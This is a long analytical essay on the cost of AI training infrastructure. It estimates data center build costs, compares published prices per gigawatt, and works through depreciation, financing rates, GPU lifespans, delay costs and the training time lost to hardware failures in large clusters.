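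Epoch AI's $12 million per megawatt excludes this equipment because it is based on a site that gets all its power from the grid. At Bernstein's figure of $2.1 million per megawatt for generators and turbines, 174 MW of facility power would cost roughly $0.37 billion, which raises the cost of the example site by about a fifth. Bernstein's figure includes backup generators, which the $12 million already covers, so some of the $0.37 billion is counted twice. On the other hand, a site without a grid connection needs spare turbines to cover breakdowns and maintenance, which add to the cost. A developer that connects to the grid later, as at Abilene, pays for both the turbines and the substation.

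The expense can still make sense if it lets the cluster start sooner. If the cluster's hardware lasts five years, it loses about $1.0 billion of value a year, so an owner who already has the chips would recover $0.37 billion by starting a little over four months earlier. This doesn't count any difference between the cost of gas and the price of grid electricity.

A cheaper alternative is what Epoch AI calls data center flexibility. The owner agrees to cut the site's consumption sharply during peak demand, perhaps 1 to 5 percent of the time, in exchange for power the utility could not otherwise have promised. The owner gives up some computing but buys less equipment.

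### A 200 MW campus

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, works through a complete AI training campus. The September draft of Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, gives these costs for a campus that draws 200 MW in total:

| Part | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| IT equipment | $5.6 billion | 68% |
| Data center facility | $2.2 billion | 27% |
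| Power infrastructure | $0.4 billion | 5% |
| Total | $8.2 billion | |

The 200 MW is facility power. At a PUE of 1.2, it leaves 166.7 MW for IT equipment, enough for about 1,170 Nvidia GB300 racks at 142 kW each. At $4 million per rack, the racks cost $4.7 billion, and the remaining $0.9 billion is for the other IT equipment.

In Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft, the same $5.6 billion comes from allocating 70 percent of the 200 MW to training hardware at $40 million per megawatt. In that draft, the facility costs $11 million per megawatt for the full 200 MW, and the $0.4 billion covers substations, transmission upgrades and the grid connection.

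If the $11 million is the price per megawatt of IT power, which is how builders usually quote it, the facility should cost $1.8 billion instead of $2.2 billion. The higher figure comes from multiplying by all 200 MW, which includes the power used for cooling.

The rack count looks too high for a different reason. The September draft divides all 166.7 MW by the power per rack, which leaves no power for the switches and storage outside the racks unless the 142 kilowatts per rack already includes a share for them. With Epoch AI's factor of 1.14, the campus could hold only about 1,030 racks. The IT equipment would then cost about $4.9 billion and the campus about $7.5 billion, 8 percent less.

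### Prices per gigawatt

A price per gigawatt is a convenient way to check an estimate. Analysts published at least six such prices between October 2025 and October 2026. They range from $35 billion to $49 billion, but some are per gigawatt of IT power, others are per gigawatt of facility power, and Epoch AI's was originally per gigawatt of server power. The table puts them on the same basis.

| Estimate | Date | As published | Power counted | Per GW of IT power | Site's part of that |
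|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | November 2025 | $44 billion | Server | $38.6 billion | $12.3 billion |
| Epoch AI | Current | $38 billion | IT | $38 billion | $12 billion |
| Bernstein, GB200 racks | October 2025 | $35 billion | Facility, judging by its rack count | about $39 billion | about $17 billion |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, GB300 racks | September 2026 | $41 billion | Facility | $49 billion | $16 billion |
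| Foxconn's chairman, Vera Rubin racks | 2026 | $47 billion | Probably facility | about $56 billion at a PUE of 1.2 | about $18 billion |
| Bank of America | October 2026 | $49 billion | Not stated | $49 billion or about $59 billion | $11 billion or $13 billion |

Epoch AI's two figures are the same estimate with different denominators. The current $38 billion consists of $26 billion for IT hardware and $12 billion for the site. The estimated cost per gigawatt of facility power has changed little, from $29 billion in a newsletter by Epoch AI (2025) to about $30 billion now.

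Bernstein's estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt nearly agrees with Epoch AI's $38 billion when both are measured per gigawatt of IT power. At $5.9 million per rack, $35 billion buys about 5,930 racks, or one for every 169 kilowatts. A GB200 rack draws about 132 kilowatts, or 150 with its share of switches and storage. The other 19 kilowatts must be cooling and losses, so Bernstein's gigawatt is facility power with a PUE of about 1.12. Per gigawatt of IT power, its estimate is about $39 billion.

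The estimates agree because two differences cancel out. Bernstein allows $3.4 million per rack for computing hardware, while Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figure of $3.9 million. But Bernstein's estimate for the site is nearly 40 percent higher, at about $17 million per megawatt of IT power compared with $12 million. Some of this difference may come from turbines, which Bernstein includes, while Epoch AI counts no power plant. At Bernstein's price, the site for the example cluster would cost $2.4 billion, and the total would be about $7.6 billion.

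With Van Nieuwerburgh's figure, by contrast, the gap widens from $3 billion in the published numbers ($41 billion against Epoch AI's $38 billion) to $11 billion per gigawatt of IT power. About $4 billion of the $11 billion comes from filling all the IT capacity with racks, and about $3.6 billion from the higher price of GB300 racks and the equipment around them. The remaining $3.6 billion comes from the more expensive site, which includes transmission upgrades that Epoch AI does not list.

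Banks send research notes to their clients, so the public mostly sees these estimates through news reports that leave out the definitions. According to Reuters' *Data center spending to more than double to $2.1 trillion by 2028* (2026), Bank of America put the cost at $49 million per megawatt in a note of October 23, 2026, with 78 percent of it for IT. Servers cost $31.4 million and networking $4.8 million. Switchgear, power distribution, generators, backup power and cooling mostly cost between $0.1 million and $1.1 million each. Even $1.1 million is about half of Bernstein's figure for generators and turbines, which suggests that Bank of America priced backup generators but no power plant. The bank estimates $57 million per megawatt for neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI chips.

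Reuters does not specify whether Bank of America's megawatts measure IT power or facility power, and the server price is consistent with either. If the bank means IT power, $31.4 million per megawatt implies $5.1 million for a GB300 rack with its share of other equipment, close to the $5.0 million that Data Gravity saw in a purchase order. If it means facility power, a Vera Rubin rack would cost about $8.8 million, close to Bernstein's $9.1 million. If the IT power reading is right, Bank of America and Van Nieuwerburgh agree almost exactly at $49 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and the whole $8 billion gap between their published figures comes from measuring power differently.

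The Foxconn figure is probably not independent of Bernstein's estimate. Mujtaba, in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, credits it to Young Liu, chairman of Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles many of Nvidia's racks. Liu spoke of 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, the same rack price as in Bernstein's parts list of June 2026.

The racks account for $32.4 billion of the $47 billion, which leaves $14.6 billion for the site, almost the same as the $14.8 billion in Bernstein's estimate of October 2025. The rise from $35 billion to $47 billion therefore comes entirely from computing hardware. The parts list doesn't show whether the $9.1 million counts the high-bandwidth memory twice. If it does, the total falls to about $43 billion.

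Epoch AI uses one price per watt for every type of chip and every year because the cost of AI chips per watt had been almost flat. But the estimated cost of computing hardware per gigawatt of facility power has risen from $20 billion in Bernstein's first estimate to between $28 billion and $32 billion in Liu's version. Part of that increase reflects the memory shortage and could reverse. Until it does, Epoch AI's $38 billion figure will probably be too low for sites that fill up with Vera Rubin racks.

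Nvidia's own estimate, given on an earnings call in 2025, was higher than all of these, at $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. Bernstein thought at the time that Nvidia was looking ahead to later, more expensive chips. Broadcom and AMD, which also sell AI chips, gave $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, but their figures cover only what a supplier could sell, not the building or anything else that other companies provide.

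A price per gigawatt must be multiplied by the kind of power it is based on, either IT power or facility power. The example cluster has 145 MW of IT power and 174 MW of facility power. At Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, it costs $5.5 billion. Multiplying that price by facility power instead gives $6.6 billion, which is 20 percent too high. Multiplying Epoch AI's $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power by IT power gives $4.4 billion, which is 20 percent too low. The full build-up gave $6.9 billion, more than any of these estimates, mainly because the formula uses about $35 million per megawatt for H100 hardware, while Epoch AI's site model uses $26 million for GB200 racks.

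## Turning the purchase price into a yearly cost

The example cluster and its site cost about $6.9 billion to build, but a three-month training run uses up only part of that. To work out how much, an estimator has to decide how long the equipment lasts, how quickly it loses value and whether to count interest.

### Depreciation at the pace of new chips

To work out how much value hardware loses during a run, Cottier and colleagues assume that chips lose value as fast as newer chips improve in performance per dollar. That rate is 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or a tenfold improvement about every seven years:

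value after *t* years = purchase price × 10^(−0.14 × *t*)

Hardware then keeps 72 percent of its price after one year, 52 percent after two and 20 percent after five. For the cost of a run they use a straight-line approximation:

cost of run = value at the start × length of run in years × 0.14 × ln 10

The last two factors multiply to 0.32. In practice, the calculation uses chip-hours, because outsiders can find that total more often than the separate figures for chip count and run length. The approximation slightly overstates the loss in value. For a year-long run, it gives 32 percent of the starting value, compared with 28 percent on the exact curve. For a 90-day run on the example cluster, which has $5.14 billion of new hardware, it gives $409 million, compared with $393 million on the exact curve.

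Depreciation starts when a chip model reaches its first buyers, which Cottier and colleagues put at 90 days after it goes on sale. By December 2026 the H100 had been available for about four years, so the same 90-day run on the same cluster would then cost only about $110 million.

The depreciation rate is uncertain, with a 90 percent confidence range of 0.10 to 0.18. Using the low end reduced the cost estimates by 15 percent on average, and using the high end raised them by 10 percent. These changes are small because a faster rate lowers the hardware's value at the start of a run but raises the share of that value the run uses up. With new chips, only the second effect applies, and the same range changes the cost of the example run by 29 percent in either direction.

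Cottier and colleagues leave out hardware failures, based on evidence from the training of BLOOM, an open language model. Its developers used 384 of Nvidia's A100 chips and saw one or two failures a week. Even if every failure had destroyed a chip, the chips would have lasted 3.7 years on average, and Nvidia repairs or replaces defective ones under warranty. Cottier and colleagues also leave out interest, which matters more.

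### The capital recovery factor

Epoch AI counts interest by using a capital recovery factor, the fraction of a purchase price that the owner must earn each year to repay it with interest over its life. For a yearly rate *i* and a life of *n* years:

capital recovery factor = *i* / (1 − (1 + *i*)^(−*n*))

Turning the purchase price into a yearly cost works like calculating equal payments on a mortgage. Repaying $100 over five years takes $20 a year without interest and $26 a year at 9.5 percent interest.

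Epoch AI multiplies the purchase price by 0.24 for servers and networking and by 0.13 for buildings. The rate behind these factors is the average return that lenders and shareholders require from computer services companies. It applies even to a hyperscaler that pays in cash, since its shareholders could have invested that money elsewhere. The two factors, and the totals Epoch AI gives for shorter and longer hardware lives, are consistent with a rate of about 9.5 percent and lives of roughly 5.5 years for servers and 15 years for buildings.

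The example cluster's yearly cost is $5.14 billion × 0.24, or $1.23 billion. Dividing the price evenly over 5.5 years without interest would give $0.93 billion. Interest therefore raises the yearly cost by $0.30 billion, or about a third.

### One gigawatt for one year

Epoch AI's 2026 model covers a typical hyperscaler site in the United States with one gigawatt of IT power, full of GB200 racks. It comes to $8.5 million per megawatt a year, or $8.5 billion for the site. Multiplying the costs from the previous section by the two factors reproduces most of that:

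| Item | Calculation | Cost per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and network | $26 billion × 0.24 | $6.2 billion | 73% |
| Site | $12 billion × 0.13 | $1.6 billion | 18% |
| Electricity | 7.1 billion kWh × 8.34 cents | $0.6 billion | 7% |
| Maintenance, site staff, land, taxes, water | Remainder | about $0.1 billion | 1% |
| Total | | $8.5 billion | |

Epoch AI calculates the yearly electricity cost for 1 GW of IT power. It multiplies that power by an average PUE of 1.14 and by a utilization rate of 71 percent, because the equipment rarely draws its full capacity. Over a year's 8,760 hours, this comes to 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours. The price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour is an average of industrial rates across US states, weighted by the number of data center projects in each. If the price doubled, the total yearly cost would rise by only 7 percent.

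The remainder is uncertain because Epoch AI's two factors are rounded, and it could be as high as $0.5 billion. Epoch AI bases maintenance costs on a real-estate lifecycle estimate that it checked against company filings. It calculates site staff costs by multiplying a headcount from a consultancy's analysis by typical wages. Even a thousand employees at $150,000 each would cost only $0.15 billion a year. Land doesn't wear out, so Epoch AI counts only the return that the money spent on it could have earned elsewhere. Taxes stay low because most states exempt data center equipment from sales tax and many sites receive property tax abatements. A site without those tax breaks would pay noticeably more.

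An older calculation gives a similar split. In *GPU Cloud Economics Explained*, Patel and Nishball (2023) compared the monthly costs of servers in rented data center space. An ordinary server cost $301 in capital and $220 in hosting, which covers space, power and cooling. A server with eight H100s cost $7,025 in capital and $1,871 in hosting. Hosting therefore made up 21 percent of the H100 server's total, compared with 27 percent for everything except servers and networking in Epoch AI's model.

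### The example cluster

The same method applied to the 100,000 H100s, with 145 MW of IT power and 174 MW of facility power, gives:

| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and network | $5.14 billion × 0.24 | $1.23 billion |
| Site | $1.74 billion × 0.13 | $0.23 billion |
| Electricity | 174 MW at 71% use | $0.09 billion |
| Everything else | Epoch AI's remainder, scaled to 145 MW | $0.02 billion |
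| Total | | $1.57 billion |

That is $10.8 million per megawatt, well above Epoch AI's $8.5 million. It equals the figure in the previous version of Epoch AI's model, which assumed a 100 MW site with Nvidia's own-brand H100 servers. The GB200 racks have a lower hardware cost per megawatt, and that difference, multiplied by 0.24, accounts for the whole drop to $8.5 million.

A 90-day run takes a quarter of the year, so it costs about $386 million, including $22 million for electricity. This assumes the owner has other work for the cluster during the remaining nine months. If the machines stood idle, the run's share of the year's cost would be larger.

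The yearly total comes to $1.79 per chip-hour. In 2023, Patel and Nishball calculated $1.525 for a cloud company that borrowed at 13 percent, and the difference comes mainly from the hardware price. At the $3.1 billion purchase price that SemiAnalysis estimated for a hyperscaler, the example cluster would cost $1.23 per chip-hour and the 90-day run would cost $265 million.

Both methods underestimate the cost of using new chips. Cottier and colleagues' formula gives a hardware cost of about $400 million for the first 90 days, but it omits interest. The capital recovery factor includes interest but spreads the payments evenly, which gives only $304 million. Combining the loss of value from Cottier and colleagues' exact curve with 9.5 percent interest gives about $510 million, or about $595 million with the site and its running costs. Developers usually train their largest models on new chips,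 so the $386 million estimate is probably too low for a frontier run, though it is a fair average over the life of the cluster.

### How long the chips last

The assumed life of the hardware affects the yearly cost more than any other assumption in the model. Epoch AI calculates that the 1 GW site would cost about $13 billion a year if its IT equipment lasted three years, and $7 billion if it lasted seven.

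| Hardware life | 1 GW site, per year | Example cluster, per year | 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $13 billion | $2.4 billion | $590 million |
| 5.5 years | $8.5 billion | $1.6 billion | $386 million |
| 7 years | $7 billion | $1.4 billion | $340 million |

Published estimates assume useful lives across this whole range. ChinaTalk compares American and Chinese data centers over only three years of operation, on the grounds that data center GPUs often last no longer. In January 2025, Meta lengthened the life it assumes for certain servers and network equipment to 5.5 years, which it expected to reduce its 2025 depreciation expense by about $2.9 billion.

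Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, argues that the large technology companies overestimate how long their chips will last. He estimates that they will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. As Rajgopal (2026) recounts in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied in November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer.

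Few chips seem to wear out within six years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, cites records from Delta, a research cluster in Illinois, where technicians replaced four of 448 A100s over 895 days and two of 608 H100s over 146 days. Those are annual rates of 0.36 percent for the A100s and 0.82 percent for the H100s, although two replacements are too few to make the H100 rate reliable. A much higher figure of 9 percent a year also circulates. It comes from Meta's report of 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, about half of them due to GPUs and their memory. But Meta was counting interruptions, and a restart fixes most memory errors.

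Cloud companies have also kept chips in service for a long time. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight. These ages are counted from each model's launch, so many of the individual cards were younger.

A chip that still works may be worth little, however. Rajgopal separates several measures that people in this debate confuse. Historical cost is what the company paid, which accountants spread over the chip's assumed life. Value in use is what the chip will earn inside the company. Exit value is what a buyer would pay for it today, and replacement value is what the same computing power would cost to buy now. Burry objects to how fast companies write off historical cost, while Nadella's answer is about value in use. Cottier and colleagues' formula tracks replacement value because it follows the price-performance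 of newer chips.

Rental prices offer some evidence on exit value. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, cites the prices that customers still pay for older chips as evidence against Burry. Amazon began renting out the A100 at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and according to Zeoli, the chip rented for $1.02 to $1.58 six years later. The price fell by an average of 18 percent a year, but it is still about three times the $0.40 hourly cost of running the chip. The cloud company CoreWeave signed an A100 contract in August 2026 that runs until 2029, although Patel and Nishball had dismissed its pitch of eight-year chip lives as "utter nonsense" in 2023.

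The H100's rent fell faster, from more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, when chips were scarce, to $2.75 in September 2026, a drop of nearly 30 percent a year. It also rose at times. One-year contracts reached a low of $1.70 in October 2025 and were back at $2.35 by the following March. Rajgopal warns that the market for used AI chips is thin and that shortages distort its prices, so one month's price can be misleadingly high or low.

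Zeoli argues that the timing of a chip's earnings matters more than the length of its life. In Zeoli's example, an H100 cost $40,000 in late 2023, including its share of the server, network and storage, and customers rented it 70 percent of the time. After running costs, it earned $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. If it then earns $12,000 a year until the end of year six, half of its total earnings will have come in the first two years.

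Those first three years bring in 32, 18 and 15 percent of the six-year total. Cottier and colleagues' formula, which they derived from the price and speed of new chips rather than from rents, assigns 28, 20 and 14 percent of the purchase price to the same years. The two sets of figures are close partly because the 2023 shortage inflated the first year's earnings, but they still support assigning a higher yearly cost to new chips than to old ones.

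A uniform life of three years therefore looks too short for the H100, and 5.5 years is a reasonable average. Operators could retire old chips earlier where power is scarce. Zeoli's $0.40 an hour covers electricity and space at ordinary prices, but at a site with no spare capacity, an A100 also takes up power that a newer chip would use better.

### What borrowing costs

Large borrowers with strong backing can pay much less than 9.5 percent on debt. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up only to buy Google's TPU racks and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the systems, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest part of that $30 billion, $24 billion, carries an interest rate of 5.75 percent. The $4.5 billion without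 Broadcom's promise carries 8.5 percent, but its holders are also repaid last, so the promise explains only part of the 2.75-point gap.

Buildings can cost more to finance. TeraWulf, which is building a data center at Lake Mariner in New York for Anthropic's use, pays 7.75 percent on $3.2 billion of debt, even though Google has promised to step in if the tenant stops paying rent. Epoch AI's analyst thinks the rate reflects the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

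For the example cluster, with a hardware life of 5.5 years, these rates give:

| Interest rate | Hardware cost per year |
|---|---|
| 5.75% (debt with Broadcom's backing) | $1.12 billion |
| 8.5% (debt without it) | $1.21 billion |
| 9.5% (close to Epoch AI's model) | $1.23 billion |
| 13% (a small cloud company in 2023) | $1.37 billion |

Going from the lowest rate to the highest raises the yearly cost by 22 percent. Shortening the life from seven years to three nearly doubles it. The lower rows of the table also matter to companies that borrow cheaply, because lenders rarely fund a whole project and shareholders expect a higher return than lenders do.

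Hyperscalers long paid for most of their construction from cash flow, but their spending is catching up with it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June 2026 finding that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. *AI's payback math* (Chang, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow over the previous twelve months turned negative for the first time since 2023. Hyperscalers will therefore have to borrow more of the money, at the interest rates lenders charge.

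Those lenders grew more cautious in the autumn. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that worldwide debt issues for AI fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Monthly totals swing with a few large deals, so part of the drop may be chance. But CoreWeave's bonds also fell below 80 percent of face value in mid-October, when the company had about $52 billion of debt and lease obligations, according to 环球网's *10万亿美元AI狂欢成美国隐忧* (2026).

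Falling bond prices raise the yearly cost of hardware because they raise the rate on the next loan. Suppose a bond with five years left pays 9 percent a year on its face value. A buyer who gets it at 80 percent of face value earns about 15 percent a year, and new lenders will want something similar. At 15 percent, the hardware in the example would cost $1.44 billion a year. Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing, but that was before the market tightened, and it relied mostly on deals that a richer company had backed.

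### What a delay costs

Servers lose value and tie up money whether or not they have electricity. At Epoch AI's factor of 0.24, $26 billion of servers and networking costs $6.2 billion a year, so one gigawatt of installed equipment loses about $0.5 billion for each month it waits for power. Interest makes up about $0.2 billion of this, and the rest is the value of the useful life that the chips lose while they wait. The loss is larger for new chips. At Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rate, they lose about $0.7 billion of their value in the first month, and interest brings the total to nearly $0.9 billion.

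The example cluster loses about $0.1 billion a month in the same situation, or $0.12 billion if the finished site is idle too. Interest on the hardware also strengthens the case for building gas turbines on the site. When it is included, the turbines pay for themselves if they let the cluster start three and a half months earlier, rather than a little over four.

Accenture (2026) estimates that a year's delay at a 100 MW facility defers more than $1 billion of revenue for a company that provides AI models. At Epoch AI's rate, the same facility costs $0.85 billion a year to own and run. The two figures should not be added together, since the revenue would have paid for the costs.

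How much a delay costs depends on what the owner has already bought. A developer that has bought only land loses very little by waiting, while one with a building full of servers and no substation loses the most. The lenders behind Anthropic's TPU racks release their money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive, so they never fund equipment that is still months away.

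A capital recovery factor covers only the years of operation, so it leaves out the interest that the owner pays during construction, even when the project runs on schedule. Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. If the owner of the example site spent the $1.74 billion evenly over 18 months, interest at 9.5 percent would add about $0.12 billion, or 7 percent of the site's cost. When Epoch AI estimates opening dates from satellite images, it allows 150 days for fitting out the building between the completion of the roof and the first operation. Each month that the servers are on site during that period costs the example cluster another $0.1 billion.

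Accounts show how much companies have spent on assets not yet in service. Alphabet had $78.6 billion of these at the end of 2025, up from $50.6 billion a year earlier, according to its filing (edgar.tools, 2026). The *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure* from edgar.tools shows $50.5 billion of construction in progress, up from $26.8 billion. Most of this is normal for fast-expanding companies, and the accounts don't separate delayed projects from those on schedule. At 9.5 percent, holding this $129 billion costs about $12 billion a year, which estimates built up from finished sites leave out.

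Delays became more common in 2026, or at least more visible. *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026) reports that the regulatory data firm RegLayer counted at least 47 large US data center projects that developers had delayed or withdrawn, or that had failed to win approval. The count includes both projects that will open late and projects that will never open, so it can't be converted into a cost. 环球网 reports that Bernstein analysts considered only about 35 percent of planned US projects credible.

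*The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) lists equipment shortages, labor shortages and slow permits among the causes. Power and permit problems delayed some of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank's Stargate sites. In September, Oracle warned its partners in a New Mexico project that electricity might arrive late, but it kept the project's opening date.

A developer can also lose its customer because of a delay. Anthropic has a $45 billion contract with the British cloud company Nscale for computing capacity at a site in West Virginia. According to one report, Anthropic may be able to cancel the contract if Nscale fails to finance the site or misses the delivery deadline.

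## Adding experiments, failed runs and research staff

The estimate of $386 million for a 90-day run assumes that all 100,000 chips work without a break, but large clusters stop several times a day. Developers also use a great deal of computing before the final run, and they pay the researchers who plan it. A parts list omits these costs, so an estimator needs other evidence.

### How one fault stops a cluster

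Chips that train one model together usually work in synchronized steps. In each step, every group of chips processes its own share of the training data and calculates how the model should change. The groups then combine their results and update their copies of the model before starting the next step. If one chip fails, the others can't finish the step.

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that in most systems, every chip has to restart after a failure from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training. The cluster has to detect the fault, find a replacement machine, rebuild its network connections, load the checkpoint and repeat every step taken since. Failures fall on average halfway between two checkpoints, so the average repeated work is half the interval.

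Goodput is the share of paid computing time that advances the training run. *Sparse Checkpointing for Fast and Reliable MoE Training* (2024) gives a compact formula for it. With the restart time added, it reads:

goodput ≈ 1 / (1 + *s*/*T*) × 1 / (1 + (*T*/2 + *r*)/*M*)

Here *s* is how long training pauses to save a checkpoint, *T* is the time between checkpoints, *r* is the restart time and *M* is the average running time between failures.

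Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) supplies all four numbers for a small cluster. Lablup, which makes cluster management software, monitored 480 of Nvidia's B200 chips as they trained a language model called Solar Open in late 2025. Saving a checkpoint took about 18 seconds, and the cluster saved one every 133.5 minutes. Reloading after a failure took 33 minutes, and failures came every 56.2 hours, or 3,372 minutes:

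- saving: 0.3 / 133.5 = 0.2 percent
- repeated work and reloading: (66.75 + 33) / 3,372 = 3.0 percent
- goodput: about 97 percent

Lablup's own total for the loss is 2.2 percent because it leaves out the reloading.

Saving checkpoints more often, every 45 minutes, would have raised goodput to nearly 98 percent. That interval comes from a standard rule, which sets the best interval at the square root of 2 × *s* × *M*.

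Larger clusters lose more because they have more parts that can fail. *SPARe* (2026), a paper on fault-tolerant training, cites evidence that the time between failures shrinks in proportion to the number of GPUs. According to *MCCL* (2026), a job on 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure in less than half an hour even if each network link lasted five years on average.

Restarts also take longer on larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, found that setting up network connections took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. At 100,000 GPUs, they expect a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to 10 minutes, which would leave as few as 8 useful minutes out of every 18, or 44 percent.

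That calculation counts each restart as part of the 18 minutes. If the 18 minutes instead cover only the running time between failures, the formula gives about 56 percent, assuming 18-second saves and a checkpoint roughly every four minutes. Either way, a cluster of this size would waste around half its time using the ordinary method.

### Interruptions in real runs

Meta's Llama 3 training run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes about 78 percent of these stoppages to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. More than 90 percent of the time still went to useful training. For smaller jobs at Meta, with 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs, *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) estimates that useful training took up about 90 percent of the time on average, assuming ideal checkpoint intervals.

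Later runs had very different results:

| Run | GPUs | Time between interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption | Goodput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open (2025) | 480 | 56 hours | 27,000 | about 97%, calculated |
| Beam (2026) | 6,144 | 4.7 hours | 29,000 | 77%; 92% after fixes |
| ByteDance (2025) | 9,600 | not published | not published | 97% |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 | over 90% |
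| Meta (2026) | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,000 | 95–97% |

The largest run had among the highest goodput, because its machines failed only about a third as often per GPU-hour as those that trained Beam. Salpekar and colleagues, who report the 32,000-GPU run, say faulty GPU computation used to be the leading cause of interruptions at Meta but fell to fourth after engineers dealt with specific faults and isolated bad GPUs more aggressively. Solar Open and Beam also ran on newer chips, which may have had more early faults.

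The forecast of a failure every 18 minutes looks pessimistic given their own data. At the rate of the 32,000-GPU run, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 50 minutes, and at Llama 3's rate, every 30 minutes. Only the Solar Open and Beam rates give intervals as short as 16 or 17 minutes.

Beam, an open model from Reflection AI, has the most detailed public accounts. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the main training phase lasted 21.9 days and included 103 recoveries. The cluster did other work for 1.7 of those days. Failures and their consequences took up roughly another 3.3 days, or 47 minutes per recovery.

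The median restart took only 9.7 minutes, so repeated steps and some long stoppages must account for the rest of the lost time. Reflection AI mentions power failures that made its entire fleet unusable, and network card faults that left the job hanging without an error message. For the last fifth of the steps, its engineers adjusted the alerts, the checkpoint frequency and the hardware checks, and goodput rose from 73 to 92 percent.

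Goodput also leaves out the cost of running below normal speed. After each restart, the Beam cluster took a median of 34 minutes to get back to 90 percent of its normal speed. The chips reached 21 percent of their theoretical peak speed in steady training but averaged 18 percent. Together with the 77 percent goodput, this means the run did about two thirds of the work that the same chips would have done at steady speed without stopping. Anyone who assumed steady speed throughout would have to multiply their estimate by about 1.5.

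Spare GPUs also add to the cost. Reflection AI used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the others for lower-priority work and as replacements. The 6,144 GPUs in the run therefore sat in racks that held 6,912.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, keeps spare machines ready too. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports goodput of up to 97 percent over three months on 9,600 GPUs. The system can save a checkpoint after every step with less than 0.9 percent overhead. When it can't quickly find the faulty machine, it removes a whole group of suspect machines and continues training.

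Faults that raise no alarm are the hardest to handle. About 10 percent of incidents across all training jobs on ByteDance's platform were jobs that hung, and engineers needed more than an hour and a half to diagnose one of them. Meta traced 37 interruptions caused by wrong calculations on its 32,000 GPUs to seven machines, and some of the investigations took days. Slow machines also waste time. Lablup cites a study of production clusters in which delays from lagging parts of a job took up 10.4 percent of all GPU hours, although the causes were mostly uneven workloads and software pauses.

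Another way to limit the damage from a failure is to keep most of the cluster training. Salpekar and colleagues divided 98,000 H100s into 12 groups of about 8,200, each with a full copy of the model. When one group fails, the other 11 resume training after a short stall. They calculate that this raises effective training time from 44 to 80 percent, assuming a total stall of three minutes.

In their test, however, the cluster stalled for about three minutes at the failure and for another 100 seconds when the group rejoined. Counting both stalls gives about 72 percent. They found two causes of delay that they could remove, but so far they had run only one short test.

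Customers who rent a cluster also depend on how well the provider runs it. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) compares three typical cloud providers for a job on 4,096 of a cluster's 5,184 GPUs. All three charge $4 per GPU-hour, but lost time costs the customer 6 percent of the rent at the best provider and 21 percent at the worst, a difference of about $27 million a year.

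These results come from assumed inputs, not measurements. Much of the gap comes from assuming that the worst provider takes an hour to notice a failure and the best takes 15 minutes. When the workload is many small jobs, the loss stays below 1 percent because a fault stops only one of them.

If the example run needs 90 days of uninterrupted work, goodput changes its cost as follows:

| Goodput | Length of run | Cost |
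|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 days | $386 million |
| 97% | 93 days | $398 million |
| 90% | 100 days | $429 million |
| 77% | 117 days | $501 million |
| 44% | 205 days | $877 million |

An estimator should correct for time lost to failures only when the length of the run is calculated, for example by dividing the amount of arithmetic by the speed of the chips. If a developer reports that a run took 90 days, that figure already includes the lost time.

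### Computing beyond the final run

The final training run is only part of the computing behind a model, even if nothing fails. Developers first train small versions, test ideas, generate synthetic data and train models they never release.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of research computing spending that went to final training runs at three companies. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, had to disclose this spending when they listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu divided the estimated cost of the final runs by that spending. They matched each spending period to the models released one quarter later, because a company pays for a model's computing months before its release.

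They estimated most final runs from the number of arithmetic operations:

cost of run = operations / (peak operations per GPU-hour × utilization) × price per GPU-hour

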